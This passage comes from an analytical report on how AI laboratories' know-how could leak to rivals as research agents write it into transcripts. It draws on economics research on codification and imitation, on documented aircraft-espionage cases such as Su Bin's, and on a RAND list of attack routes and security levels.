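| Chance that the spies get at least half of the know-how | Less than 0.01% | 10% |

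The expected loss is the number of people, times the chance that each cooperates with spies, times the share of the know-how that each holds. It is 10% for the researchers (200 × 1% × 5%) and 5% for the supervisors (10 × 1% × 50%), so automation halves the expected loss. Both figures count the same knowledge twice if two recruits supply it. But automation also makes a serious leak much more likely, because a single supervisor can supply half of the know-how. To get that much from researchers, spies would have to recruit at least ten in the same year, even if none of their knowledge overlapped.

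Whether ten supervisors or 200 partial experts are safer depends on what the thief wants. If the most valuable secret is a trick that fits into a sentence, and any researcher on the right team might know it, the ten supervisors are much safer because fewer people can give it away. If the secret is a method that works only when someone understands most of the training pipeline, the 200 partial experts protect it better because no single one of them can give it away.

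The example also assumes that spies can approach everyone. An intelligence service with the time and money for only ten serious approaches a year could reach 5% of the researchers or all of the supervisors. It could expect to get 0.5% of the know-how from the researchers or 5% from the supervisors, so automation would make the expected loss ten times as large.

Supervisors may not cooperate with rivals at the same rate as researchers did. A company can vet ten people more thoroughly and pay them better, which would lower the rate. But rivals can also identify supervisors more easily and offer each of them far more, which could raise it. If rivals approach everyone, the advantage of having fewer people disappears if a supervisor is just twice as likely to cooperate as a researcher was.

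The 50% figure is the most doubtful. Supervisors cover more projects than researchers did, but the people Suh and colleagues interviewed struggled to reconstruct what their agents had done. If each supervisor understands only 20% of the important know-how in usable detail, the expected loss falls to 2%, and no single recruit could give the spies half of that know-how.

Employees also leave without passing anything to a rival, and in those cases concentrating know-how in fewer people only hurts the company. In the example, ten of the 200 researchers have an average piece of know-how (200 × 5%), but only five of the ten supervisors do (10 × 50%). If each supervisor has just 20% of the know-how, only two do. Two resignations could then leave nobody who understands a particular part of the work, and the company couldn't easily refuse its supervisors' demands or replace them when they fall ill.

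### Corrections become part of the record

A company can reduce this dependence by getting supervisors to write down what they know, which they do without special effort when they work with agents. When a supervisor tells an agent that a dataset is too small to support its conclusion, the transcript includes that message, the experiment that prompted it, and what the agent did next. Two people discussing the same problem in conversation would probably have recorded none of this.

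If ten supervisors each typed 20 corrections a day, the company would have 50,000 after a year of 250 working days, each stored with the work it concerned. Many would be trivial. But a reader could compare the cases where a supervisor let an agent continue with those where the same supervisor stopped it, and might begin to see a pattern that the supervisor had never put into words.

Some judgement would still be missing from the records. Supervisors often give an instruction such as "use the larger dataset" without saying how they knew that the smaller one was misleading. A supervisor's decision to let an agent continue does not show whether they examined the result carefully or looked at it at all. Questions that people considered and rejected before starting an agent leave no transcript, so the records will show more about how to correct a project than about how to choose one.

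When supervisors type out more of their judgement, the company loses less if one of them resigns, but a thief gains more from the files. In the example, spies who wanted half of the laboratory's know-how had to recruit one of the ten supervisors. If the supervisors' corrections eventually contained much of that knowledge, anyone with access to the transcripts could take it without recruiting a supervisor.

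## Whether written knowledge is easier to imitate

A transcript that contains a supervisor's corrections is easy to copy, but the person who copies it may not be able to do what the supervisor does. Economists and sociologists were studying this problem long before research agents existed. Manufacturers, laser laboratories and weapons programmes have generally found imitation much harder than some economic models imply. Those models treat knowledge as a public good, meaning that one company's use of it leaves no less for others and that passing it on costs nothing, so a rival could catch up for the price of a copy. However, some of the obstacles that made imitation hard in those fields are smaller in software.

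### The cost of writing things down

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, treat codification as an investment with a large fixed cost. Someone has to work out what the experts do, settle on terms to describe it and write it up. Each further copy costs almost nothing. Codification is therefore worthwhile when many people will use the knowledge and it will stay useful for a while.

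Suppose an engineer needs 40 hours to document a method, and the document saves each later user two hours of asking colleagues. The time saved equals the time spent writing once 20 people have used the document. A team with only five likely users will leave the method unwritten, even though they could describe it. Much of what looks like tacit knowledge may be unwritten for this reason, including the settings that machine-learning papers leave out.

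Written knowledge is also useful only to readers who understand it. Cowan and colleagues use the word "codebook" for the vocabulary and background that writer and reader share. An electrical engineer can learn a great deal from a circuit diagram that means nothing to most other people. Experts may know their codebook so well that they never consult or mention it. An observer could then conclude that they work by intuition when they are applying things they once read in a textbook.

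An AI company has a codebook too. A note that a run "used the v3 mix with the old warmup" is useless to a reader who doesn't know what those names refer to, but the definitions are probably somewhere in the company's code. A spy who copies the whole directory gets much of the codebook, far more than one who takes a single document. This is a reason to think bulk theft not only yields more files but also makes each one more useful.

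Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, objected that Cowan and colleagues had neglected the difference between know-what, or knowledge about the world, and know-how, or skill. Knowing that a certain learning rate worked in a certain experiment is know-what, while choosing a sensible rate for a new model takes know-how. Johnson and colleagues also argued that knowledge loses some of its character when someone codifies it, and that codification isn't always progress. For example, the speedrun logs in which an agent rejected row normalisation because of its own bugs are codified but misleading.

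The objection applies well to research records, which contain far more know-what than know-how. However, a reader who already knows the field may be able to rebuild some of the skill from a long record of choices and their results.

### The cost of using a copy

A rival that wants to use someone else's method has to get a copy, make sense of it and have whatever it takes to put the method into practice. Economists call the last of these complementary assets. For a factory product they include plant, trained workers and a sales force. For a training method they are mainly chips, data and engineers. The cost of imitation is then a simple sum:

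Cost of imitation = copying + interpretation + complementary assets

A rival that developed the method itself would need the same complementary assets. Copying therefore saves it the cost of the original research, minus the costs of copying and interpretation.

The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues studied the total cost of imitating 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, including research, prototypes, plant and equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reported that legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation on average and took about 70% as long. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, Mansfield relied on estimates from the innovating companies.

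The cost ratio varied widely around the averages. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that it was below 40% or above 90% for about half of the products. For about one product in seven, the imitator saved nothing. In many of these cases, long experience with related products had given the innovator know-how that its patents did not disclose.

Mansfield also asked the companies how a patent would have changed the cost of imitating their unpatented products. The median answer was an increase of only about 6%. For two products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster, because the company would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret. Two products are very few, and these are the companies' own estimates, but they illustrate the effect of disclosure more directly than the averages do. Putting essential information in writing where rivals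 can read it makes a large difference when that information is short and is all they lack.

Interpretation can be expensive even when the owner is trying to help. *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* (Kogut and Zander, 2003; first published in 1993) cites a study by David Teece of 27 projects in which companies transferred technology. The transfer accounted for between 2% and 59% of a project's total cost. This cost fell each time a company repeated the transfer, and it was lower when the recipient had more experience. Much of the money was spent on codifying complex knowledge and teaching it. A thief gets no teaching from the owner, so interpretation probably costs a thief more than it costs a licensee.

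The table gives a made-up example in which an innovator spends 40 units on research and 60 on complementary assets. The copying and interpretation costs are assumptions chosen so that imitation from files costs 65 units, in line with Mansfield's average.

| Cost to the imitator | Know-how mostly in people | Know-how mostly in files |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 0 |
| Interpretation | 20 | 5 |
| Complementary assets | 60 | 60 |
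| Total for a rival that starts with nothing | 85 | 65 |
| Total for a rival that already has the assets | 25 | 5 |

Written records save the imitator 20 units in either case, which is less than a quarter of the cost for a rival that has to build everything and four-fifths for one that already has the assets. Mansfield's averages come from industries where imitators often had to invest in new plant, so they may understate how much written records help a large AI company that already has chips, data and engineers. We can learn little from them about a company without chips. Even the large company gives up something, because chips that are testing a stolen method can't do other work at the same time.

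### When agents do the writing

An agent produces a record as it works, so the 40 hours of documentation shrink to almost nothing. A company no longer needs 20 future readers, or even one, to justify a record. The reasoning of Cowan and colleagues implies that the company will keep nearly everything that passes through text, including much that no engineer would have bothered to write down. The main exception is the reasons behind people's judgements, which supervisors still have to type out themselves.

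When documentation took people more effort, they mostly wrote down what they expected others to need, so the existence of a manual suggested that its contents mattered. AI agents record trivial details, such as a misspelt file name, as thoroughly as decisive experiments. This makes know-how easier to copy, but it can make the valuable parts harder to find. If one page in 100,000 contained something important, an expert reading 300 pages a day would need about 333 working days to read them all. The thief could need less time if they had also stolen the company's summaries and indexes, or if a language model could do the reading well.

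A transcript also takes little effort to produce because it skips part of the work that goes into a manual. The author of a manual decides which terms to use, explains them and leaves out what doesn't matter. An agent that logs its work does little of this unless someone asks it to, so some of the work of codification moves to whoever reads the record. A company can do that work once by having an agent turn the logs into a well-organised handbook, which would help a thief as much as the company's own staff and agents.

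### The dilemma of growing companies

Companies need to spread know-how among their own people, so they have long had to decide how much of it to write down. In *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, Kogut and Zander (1992) argue that firms exist because they are better than markets at sharing and transferring the knowledge of individuals and groups. A company that opens a second factory, for example, has to reproduce its know-how there. But Kogut and Zander point out that the effort to replicate a technology also makes it easier for competitors to imitate. A company that keeps its methods obscure to prevent this may have to grow more slowly.

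The two economists tested this on Swedish manufacturers. They started from an existing list of 100 major Swedish innovations and kept those introduced after 1960 for which they could find knowledgeable people, which left 44 innovations from 20 firms. Engineers and managers who knew the history filled in questionnaires about 35 of them. The firms had transferred the ability to manufacture these products to a foreign site 82 times.

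In *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, Zander and Kogut (1995) used three questionnaire measures to explain how long it took a company to transfer a capability and how long it took rivals to imitate the product. Codifiability was the extent to which documents contained the manufacturing know-how, teachability was how easily new workers could learn it, and complexity was based on how many kinds of manufacturing process were important to the product.

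Know-how that was more codified and easier to teach moved faster within the company, but codifiability was not among the factors that determined how soon rivals imitated the product. Rivals imitated it sooner when competitors already shared more knowledge of the manufacturing process. They took longer when the innovator kept recombining its capabilities to improve the product or the process, because they had to copy something that was still changing. The trade-off between spreading know-how internally and protecting it from rivals was therefore milder than theory suggested, since these companies could write down their methods and transfer them faster without evidently being imitated sooner.

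The 1993 article used the same 82 transfers to explain who received the know-how. Half went to wholly owned subsidiaries and half to joint ventures, licensees and other partners. Kogut and Zander fitted a logit model, which relates each measure to the logarithm of the odds that the recipient was a subsidiary.

| Measure | Coefficient | Effect of one standard deviation more on the odds of a subsidiary |
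|---|---|---|
| Codifiability | −0.32 | Falls by about half |
| Teachability | −0.21 | Falls by about half |
| Complexity | +0.26 | Rises by about 85% |

All three coefficients were statistically significant at the 5% level. A one-standard-deviation increase in codifiability multiplies the odds that a subsidiary received the know-how by e^(−0.32 × 2.25), or about 0.49, where −0.32 is the coefficient and 2.25 is the standard deviation. This would lower a 50% chance to about 33%. Companies were thus more willing or able to pass know-how to outsiders when it was well documented. However, these outsiders had the owner's cooperation, and Kogut and Zander had no detailed data on how capable the recipients were.

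The finding on imitation is the best evidence here against a simple link between writing knowledge down and having it copied, but it doesn't show that stolen documents are useless. The study measured whether codified know-how leaked or helped rivals in the ordinary course of business, and codification apparently made little difference. It didn't compare rivals who had the manual with rivals who didn't, and a manual in a Swedish company's filing cabinet couldn't help a competitor who never saw it. With only 35 innovations, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

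Both factors that affected imitation are relevant to AI. Leading AI companies have a lot of knowledge in common, because they build on the same published architectures, use much of the same software and hire each other's staff. The Swedish evidence suggests that they could therefore imitate each other quickly. But a company that improves its methods every week makes its old records less valuable. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) cite histories of the aircraft and semiconductor industries that documented the same kind of advantage, from being first and from learning through production. If agents speed up research, a stolen copy of last month's work will go out of date sooner. A thief could compensate by stealing continuously, which is easier when the records sit on a network than when they have to meet a source.

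### How fast rivals learn, and which of them can use it

Industrial secrets did not last long even when they were mostly in people's heads and on paper. Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and that the details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. Theft of research records therefore shortens a lead that would have been temporary anyway, but this can still matter a great deal in AI, where methods improve so fast.

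Knowing about a technology is only a step towards building on it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure the lag between when an idea appeared and when others most often used it. Between firms, the lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, using the same companies and method. Scientists publish because they want credit, while companies have less reason to explain their technology clearly. The difference suggests that open publication speeds diffusion, although science and technology differ in other ways too. Citations also miss any use that people don't acknowledge, and people who use stolen files have good reason not to acknowledge it.

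It can also be hard to tell whether a rival is using a stolen method. Mansfield found that companies were more hesitant to send new processes abroad than new products, because they thought illegal imitation of a process was much harder to detect. Anyone can buy a product and take it apart, but a process stays inside the factory. A training method is a process too, so a rival's model may perform suspiciously well without showing how the rival trained it.

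Companies also differ in what they can do with the same information. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Research spending therefore produces new findings and also keeps the firm able to understand other people's. In data on American manufacturers, firms' research spending responded to the difficulty of learning from outside roughly as their argument predicts.

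A close competitor may be able to use a stolen file that means little to a weaker one, because the stronger company's researchers know which problems the file might solve and have probably tried some of the same failed approaches. But a close competitor is also likely to find the method soon by itself, so the theft saves it less time. A company far behind has much more to learn from the records but is less able to understand them. Rivals in between probably gain the most, since they have enough skill to understand the records and are far enough behind to need them.

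### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

The best-known evidence that written knowledge can be insufficient comes from *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins's study of attempts to copy a laser. Canadian defence researchers announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, in 1970, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. Collins interviewed the scientists and found that no laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had a working laser. Advice from someone who had never built one was not enough, and even good contacts didn't guarantee success.

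One obstacle was that the leads between the laser's capacitors and electrodes had to be short. The builders did not know this at first, so nobody wrote it down. A scientist who copied the layout of a working laser got short leads without thinking about it. Someone who worked from a circuit diagram, which doesn't show how long the wires should be, could put the heavy capacitors on the bench, connect them with longer wires and end up with a laser that didn't work.

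Unlike a circuit diagram, a training script is the thing that runs, so an exact copy includes details whose importance its author never noticed. If an odd default setting keeps a training run stable, the thief gets that setting too. Collins's result therefore carries over poorly to software on this point, at least when the thief takes the complete code, the data and a record of the software versions.

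Methods are harder to imitate from summaries and papers, which describe a method without supplying a working copy, than from code. Even with the code, a thief may struggle to adapt a method, because a different chip, dataset or model size can turn a harmless detail into a critical one, and the code doesn't show which details to keep. A working example helps with adaptation too. Hoetker and Agarwal (2007) observe that when a company closes, others lose its private knowledge and the chance to use its activities as a template, even though its patents remain public. Agents' records may preserve some of that template, because they contain the experiments as well as the result.

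### Judgement in nuclear weapons design

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers already relied on elaborate computer programs to simulate explosions, but the programs simplified the physics, so designers had to judge when to trust the results. They learned to do so by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with real tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design and testing stopped for long enough, this judgement could disappear with the people who had it, and nuclear weapons would to some extent be "uninvented". Later designers would have the documents but would need to relearn much of the craft.

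History supports this only in part. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs in 1945 and tested its own version in 1949. The delay shows that a design alone was not enough to build a bomb, but much of that time was spent producing plutonium, which is a complementary asset in the cost model. The delay therefore provides little evidence of how hard the documents were to interpret.

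An American experiment in the 1960s is evidence on the other side. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. Within about three years they had a credible design. They had no experienced designer to learn from, but they could describe a test they wanted to run, and experts would tell them what the result would have been. This feedback made up for much of the missing personal instruction. Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment did not test the most practical part of the know-how.

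AI engineers face their own version of the designers' problem. They try out ideas in small training runs and then have to judge which results will hold in a large one. Files may record what happened at both sizes, but the next model will be different again, and someone has to decide how far the old results apply. For small models, a thief can replace much of this judgement with experiments, which need no test site and give an answer within hours or days. The judgement of people who have been through large runs is worth the most, because a thief can't learn by repeating a run twenty times if each one takes months and a large share of a company's chips.

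## Stolen aircraft designs and what the thieves could build

Aircraft are the best-documented case of design knowledge moving from paper and specialists into networked files, which spies then stole in bulk. Klaus Fuchs passed on the plutonium bomb's design at secret meetings with a courier, whereas by the 2000s hackers in China could copy files about American military aircraft without leaving the country. China now flies its own stealth fighters, but researchers disagree about how much the stolen files helped.

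### How the designs got onto networks

Aircraft engineers drew most parts by hand until computer-aided design spread in the late 20th century. With a digital model, hundreds of people can work on one aircraft at once, and machine tools can cut parts from the files. Modern aircraft would be hard to design any other way. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, report that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Onboard software grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35, a stealth fighter that the United States developed with its allies.

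More than 6,000 engineers from different companies worked on the F-35. The main contractor, Lockheed Martin, handed parts of the work to other firms, which could hire their own subcontractors. Each firm kept the files it needed on its own network, so a thief could choose the firm with the worst security.

### The F-35 intrusions

In April 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35's design and electronics. Officials quoted in the article said the project kept its most sensitive material on computers with no internet connection.

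Der Spiegel published a larger figure in January 2015, from American intelligence documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The documents said Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of data from US military networks and contractors. Gilli and Gilli date the intrusions to 2007, 2009 and 2011, and write that the stolen data included designs of US stealth fighters. It also included personnel records and passwords, so 50 terabytes is an upper limit on the aircraft data. Both figures come from officials, not from a trial, and we can't tell from either which files the hackers' customers found useful.

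### Su Bin and the C-17

The criminal case against Su Bin is much more informative. Su, a Chinese businessman in Canada, sold cable harnesses to aircraft companies and knew the industry well. He chose targets for two hackers in the Chinese military. The Register (2016) reported that the three stole data on 32 US projects between October 2008 and March 2014, including about 220 megabytes on the F-22 stealth fighter and 65 gigabytes on the C-17, a Boeing transport aircraft.

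The number of C-17 files stolen is uncertain. The Register (2014) gives the hackers' claim of 630,000, which later accounts often repeat as fact, but prosecutors also cited one hacker's claim of 85,000. The group reported to its backers on the value of what it had stolen, so it had a reason to exaggerate.

The US Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes how the group decided what to take. On January 21, 2010, a hacker emailed Su lists of files and asked which were important. Five days later, Su returned a 1,467-page list with 146 files and folders highlighted, or about one in 500 if each page had about 50 names. The hackers needed someone who knew aircraft to make this selection, which saved them from downloading and examining files they didn't need.

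Segal notes in *After Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking, What's Next* that the C-17 material included detailed drawings and measurements of the wings and fuselage. The thieves also took the F-35's flight test plan, which took Lockheed Martin 59,959 hours of work to write. It set out how many aircraft to build for testing, how many flights to make and which instruments and techniques to use. John Korstian, the engineer responsible for the plan, told the court that such choices came from his colleagues' judgement and expertise. The plan therefore recorded judgement as well as measurements, much like a research agent's plan with a supervisor's corrections.

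Su translated the plan into Chinese. His copy contained pictures of a test aircraft that did not exist when Lockheed Martin finished the original in August 2001, so the hackers had probably found a later version. The plan would have cost about $12 million to write at $200 an hour, the rate prosecutors used to value the C-17's technical manuals. A rival with a free copy would still have to build and fly the test aircraft.

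Canadian police arrested Su in June 2014, and he pleaded guilty in March 2016. The court sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. Even after the investigation, prosecutors didn't know which company's computers some of the files had come from, because several companies had worked on the same projects.

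### A subcontractor with one IT employee

In 2016, an intruder broke into an Australian aerospace engineering firm four levels of subcontracting below the main contractors. Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, later described the attack in a talk, which iTnews covered in *Hacked Aussie Defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans*. The firm had one IT employee. The intruder got in through a helpdesk server with outdated software and found an administrator password that worked on every Windows computer in the company.

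The intruder then compressed about 30 gigabytes of documents into two files of 4 gigabytes each, disguised them as pictures and downloaded them over an ordinary web connection. The documents covered the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft, guided bombs and Australian naval ships. The intruder also read the chief engineer's email.

A partner organisation knew about the intrusion in July but didn't get legal clearance to tell the Australians until November. Investigators identified the stolen folder only because the compression command was still in a server's memory. Clarke called this very lucky, since his team often can't find out what an intruder took, or even whether the intruder took anything. The firm had to take almost its whole network offline to repair it.

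Stolen design files can be useful to thieves even when they are not classified. ARN's *Aussie contractor hack saw Joint Strike Fighter plans stolen* quotes the defence industry minister, Christopher Pyne, who stressed that the data was commercial and not classified. Kidwell's *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* is a history of the Su case written for US Air Force investigators. Kidwell judged that much of what Su's group took was also not classified, but that together the files let China reverse engineer many components.

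### Xu Yanjun and GE's engine fans

Some know-how remained hard to get from files. GE Aviation, an American engine maker, had used carbon-fibre composite fan blades since the 1990s. They are lighter than metal ones, and any rival could look at them on a parked airliner, but could not tell from looking how to make them. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, therefore approached the people who knew how.

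According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Xu targeted American aviation companies and recruited employees to travel to China. FLYING Magazine's *Chinese Intel Officer Sentenced to 20 Years for Aviation Espionage* reports that he paid their travel costs and stipends. After one GE engineer gave a talk at a Chinese university, Xu asked the engineer for technical details and then for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. By then GE was cooperating with the FBI, and the engineer sent only a short document. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he came to meet the engineer.

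Xu therefore obtained very little engine data from this engineer. His request for the file list still shows that he recruited the engineer partly for access to files. Su's group had also started with a file list.

### Why the files were not enough

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that China could not simply build what it had stolen. Modern weapons are so complex that an imitator needs an advanced industry of its own before it can use foreign designs. This requirement is a demanding case of absorptive capacity. The know-how is also spread among thousands of people who learned it through years of trial and error. The Gillis quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his coauthors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

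Small mistakes matter in aircraft. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. In Gady's (2019) interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli also said that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out details or not explain how to fit the parts together.

The Gillis compare two attempts to catch up. Before the First World War, Germany matched the British battleship Dreadnought within three to five years, with little access to British technology. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It could draw on stolen files, licensed Russian aircraft, foreign aerospace companies operating there and the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, and the Gillis judged it inferior to the F-22, which the United States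 had introduced in 2005.

China has struggled to build engines for its fighters. It spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, but the one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and the aircraft entered service with an older, weaker model. The engines in an earlier fighter, which China based on a Russian design, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours at one point, compared with every 400 for the Russian original.

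Other parts of the case are weaker. The Gillis had little information about the J-20's radar and data processing, so they inferred problems there from reported trouble with its flight control software. They also put China's cost advantage at only 14 to 20%, but the prices they cite, $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30%.

In 2017, the Air Force estimated that restarting F-22 production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the original procurement cost, even though the United States had designed the aircraft and had every document. That sum includes replacing tools and suppliers, so it doesn't measure lost know-how alone. The United States also needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. Almost all the experts had left, but the original makers had also kept few records, so the example is partly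 evidence for the value of records, which research agents produce in abundance.

### The replies, and Chinese aircraft since 2019

Even if the J-20 is worse than the F-22, it may still be better than the aircraft China would have built without espionage. James Anderson, a former acting US under secretary of defence, said in The National Interest's *China's J-20 Stealth Fighter* that espionage had made it more advanced. Mauro Gilli agreed that having foreign designs is much better than not having them. The two sides are closer than they seem, because the Gillis ask whether theft lets a country catch up cheaply, while Anderson asks whether it helps at all.

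Other critics thought the Gillis underestimated China. The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was already second only to the United States in stealth. The Gillis answered in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that China also lagged in engines and aerospace software. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the debate in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as the original article. The Gillis had criticised Michael Horowitz, among other scholars, for assuming that specific military technologies are easy to copy. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, warned that China might match US military technology, which the Soviet Union never did.

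Some of the Gillis' evidence is now out of date. Newer J-20s use Chinese engines. China presented a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, and two new tailless combat aircraft were seen flying a month later. The National Interest's *China's New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters* describes Chinese avionics as comparable to those of the F-22 and F-35, though still behind them, which is a much smaller gap than the Gillis described.

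According to commentary in 19FortyFive, China builds and improves aircraft quickly, but the J-20's sensors, software and supporting systems are probably less mature than American ones. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports on a US Air Force analysis, published in June 2026, which concluded that China attributes American success to advanced technology, when that success depended more on using stealth as one part of a coordinated air campaign. A stolen design file would not show how to use stealth this way. But the analysis comes from China's main military rival, and outsiders can't observe how well Chinese aircraft would perform in a war.

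On the best reading of the record, the Gillis were right that imitation is expensive and difficult, but the barrier was temporary. China needed more than two decades and a great deal of money, but it mostly caught up.

### Theft and domestic investment

Dates help separate what China stole from what it developed. China began testing the J-20 in 2010, more than ten years after the project started. The large intrusions took place in 2007, 2009 and 2011. Chinese engineers had probably settled the basic shape before most of the files arrived, and early design choices largely determine how an aircraft performs. The files could have helped more with components and testing. Su emailed his translation of the F-35 test plan in 2012, when the J-20 still had years of testing ahead.

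The C-17 case is similar. *Cyber Warfare Episode Plays Out in Court Case* (2016), from the aviation trade publication AIN, linked the stolen data to the Y-20, a Chinese transport that resembles the C-17. The Y-20 first flew in January 2013, only three years after Su marked files for the hackers to take, which is enough time to improve parts of a design but hardly enough to create a large aircraft from scratch. AIN also thought the stolen data had influenced the FC-31, the forerunner of the J-35A, partly because it looks like the F-35. That resemblance is weak evidence, since aircraft that have to evade similar radars tend to have similar shapes.

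China also learned a lot legally. Russia licensed it to produce a fighter and trained its workers, and Western aerospace firms formed joint ventures there. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony given to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2014, attributes the improvement in Chinese weapons to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, both bought and stolen. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credits most of the Chinese military's capabilities to a strategy of absorbing technology from others. Neither source says how much of this came from theft.

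Theft probably saved China time and money on many components, but its ability to make them work together depended on domestic spending and experience. Stolen drawings were not enough for engines, since China spent $22 billion on them and still had one explode.

### How AI differs from aircraft

A company that steals AI research records faces some of the same obstacles, but fewer of them.

| Needed for an aircraft | Nearest counterpart in AI | What the thief still has to find |
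|---|---|---|
| Special alloys and radar-absorbing coatings | None | Nothing |
| Precision manufacturing | None for code, which is ready to run | Chips, which most AI companies buy or rent |
| Flight tests | Training runs | Computing time, especially for large models |
| Parts from hundreds of suppliers | Training data | Similar data, if the stolen files don't include it |
| Thousands of experienced specialists | Researchers and their agents | Judgement about which results will hold at a larger scale |

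The largest difference between stolen aircraft designs and stolen AI research records is manufacturing. A thief with a drawing of a turbine blade still needs a furnace and workers who know how to cast the blade. Running a stolen training script takes no factory, and a thief who also has the logs can check whether the script reaches the loss recorded in them. China had no such quick way to check an engine drawing.

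Testing is also cheaper in AI research than in aircraft development. In an article for War on the Rocks, the Gillis describe 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code as a relatively low error rate. At that rate, the F-35's 5.6 million lines would contain about 33,000 defects, and a single one could cause a crash. A bug in a small training run usually wastes only a few hours of computing time, but one in a run that takes months is more like a failed flight test.

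A large computing cluster is therefore the closest thing in AI to an aircraft factory, but it is less specialised. The same chips can train a copied model or an original one, and a company can rent them. Even specialised equipment can change hands. The Gillis write that the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how to make quiet submarine propellers but lacked milling machines that were accurate enough. In the early 1980s, it bought such machines from a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, in breach of export controls. A company that has stolen a training method could try to get restricted chips in the same way.

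Aircraft designs also keep their value for much longer than most AI methods do. The C-17 first flew in 1991, and its files were still worth stealing almost 20 years later.

Andrea Gilli warned that a component designed for an American aircraft might cause unexpected problems when combined with Chinese parts. Similarly, a training recipe can need adjusting before it works well with another company's data, which is a partial obstacle to using a stolen one.

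## How records and expertise leave a lab

The spies who wanted American aircraft designs copied files and courted engineers, and a thief who wants an AI company's methods can do the same. Researchers may take their expertise to a new employer, disclose it for a bribe or reveal too much at a conference dinner. A lab's records can also get out when someone copies them or when the lab publishes them by mistake.

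| | Expertise | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Hiring, recruitment by spies, careless talk | Intrusion, copying by staff, accidental publication |
| Volume | What each person remembers | Anything from a page to several terabytes |
| Speed | Weeks or months to win someone over and question them | Seconds to hours once the thief has access |
| Detectability | Conversation leaves almost no trace | Copying usually leaves traces, but someone has to look for them |
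| Remedy | Few options, since people can't unlearn what they know | A court can order a known culprit to return files and stop using them |

Records and expertise often leave a lab together. An employee who joins a rival may take documents as well as what they remember of their work.

### RAND's list of attack routes

The RAND study of algorithmic insights, published in July 2026, has the most systematic list of ways to steal them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 44 attack routes, from exploiting unpatched software to an armed break-in, and took 38 of them from an earlier RAND study on the theft of model weights. Most of the six new routes exist because an insight, unlike a set of weights, can pass from one person to another in words or on a screen. The new routes include getting staff to reveal information in conversation, reading a laptop over someone's shoulder and learning from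 former employees.

Twenty experts judged which attackers could use each route and which defences would stop them. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and describes a level of security that would probably be enough to stop each class.

| Level | Attacker | Budget for one operation | Examples of what the company adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
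| 2 | One professional working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten professionals working for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Formal compartments, monitoring for insider threats |
| 4 | 100 specialists working for a year with state support | Up to $10 million | Shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists working for years with state support | Up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, living quarters on site |

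Levels 1 and 2 are mostly basic good practice. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a laboratory works, and the experts disagreed about whether the gain in security was worth it. Those with backgrounds in traditional cybersecurity doubted that a company needed soundproof rooms and shielding, while those with backgrounds in intelligence mostly considered them essential against a hostile state.

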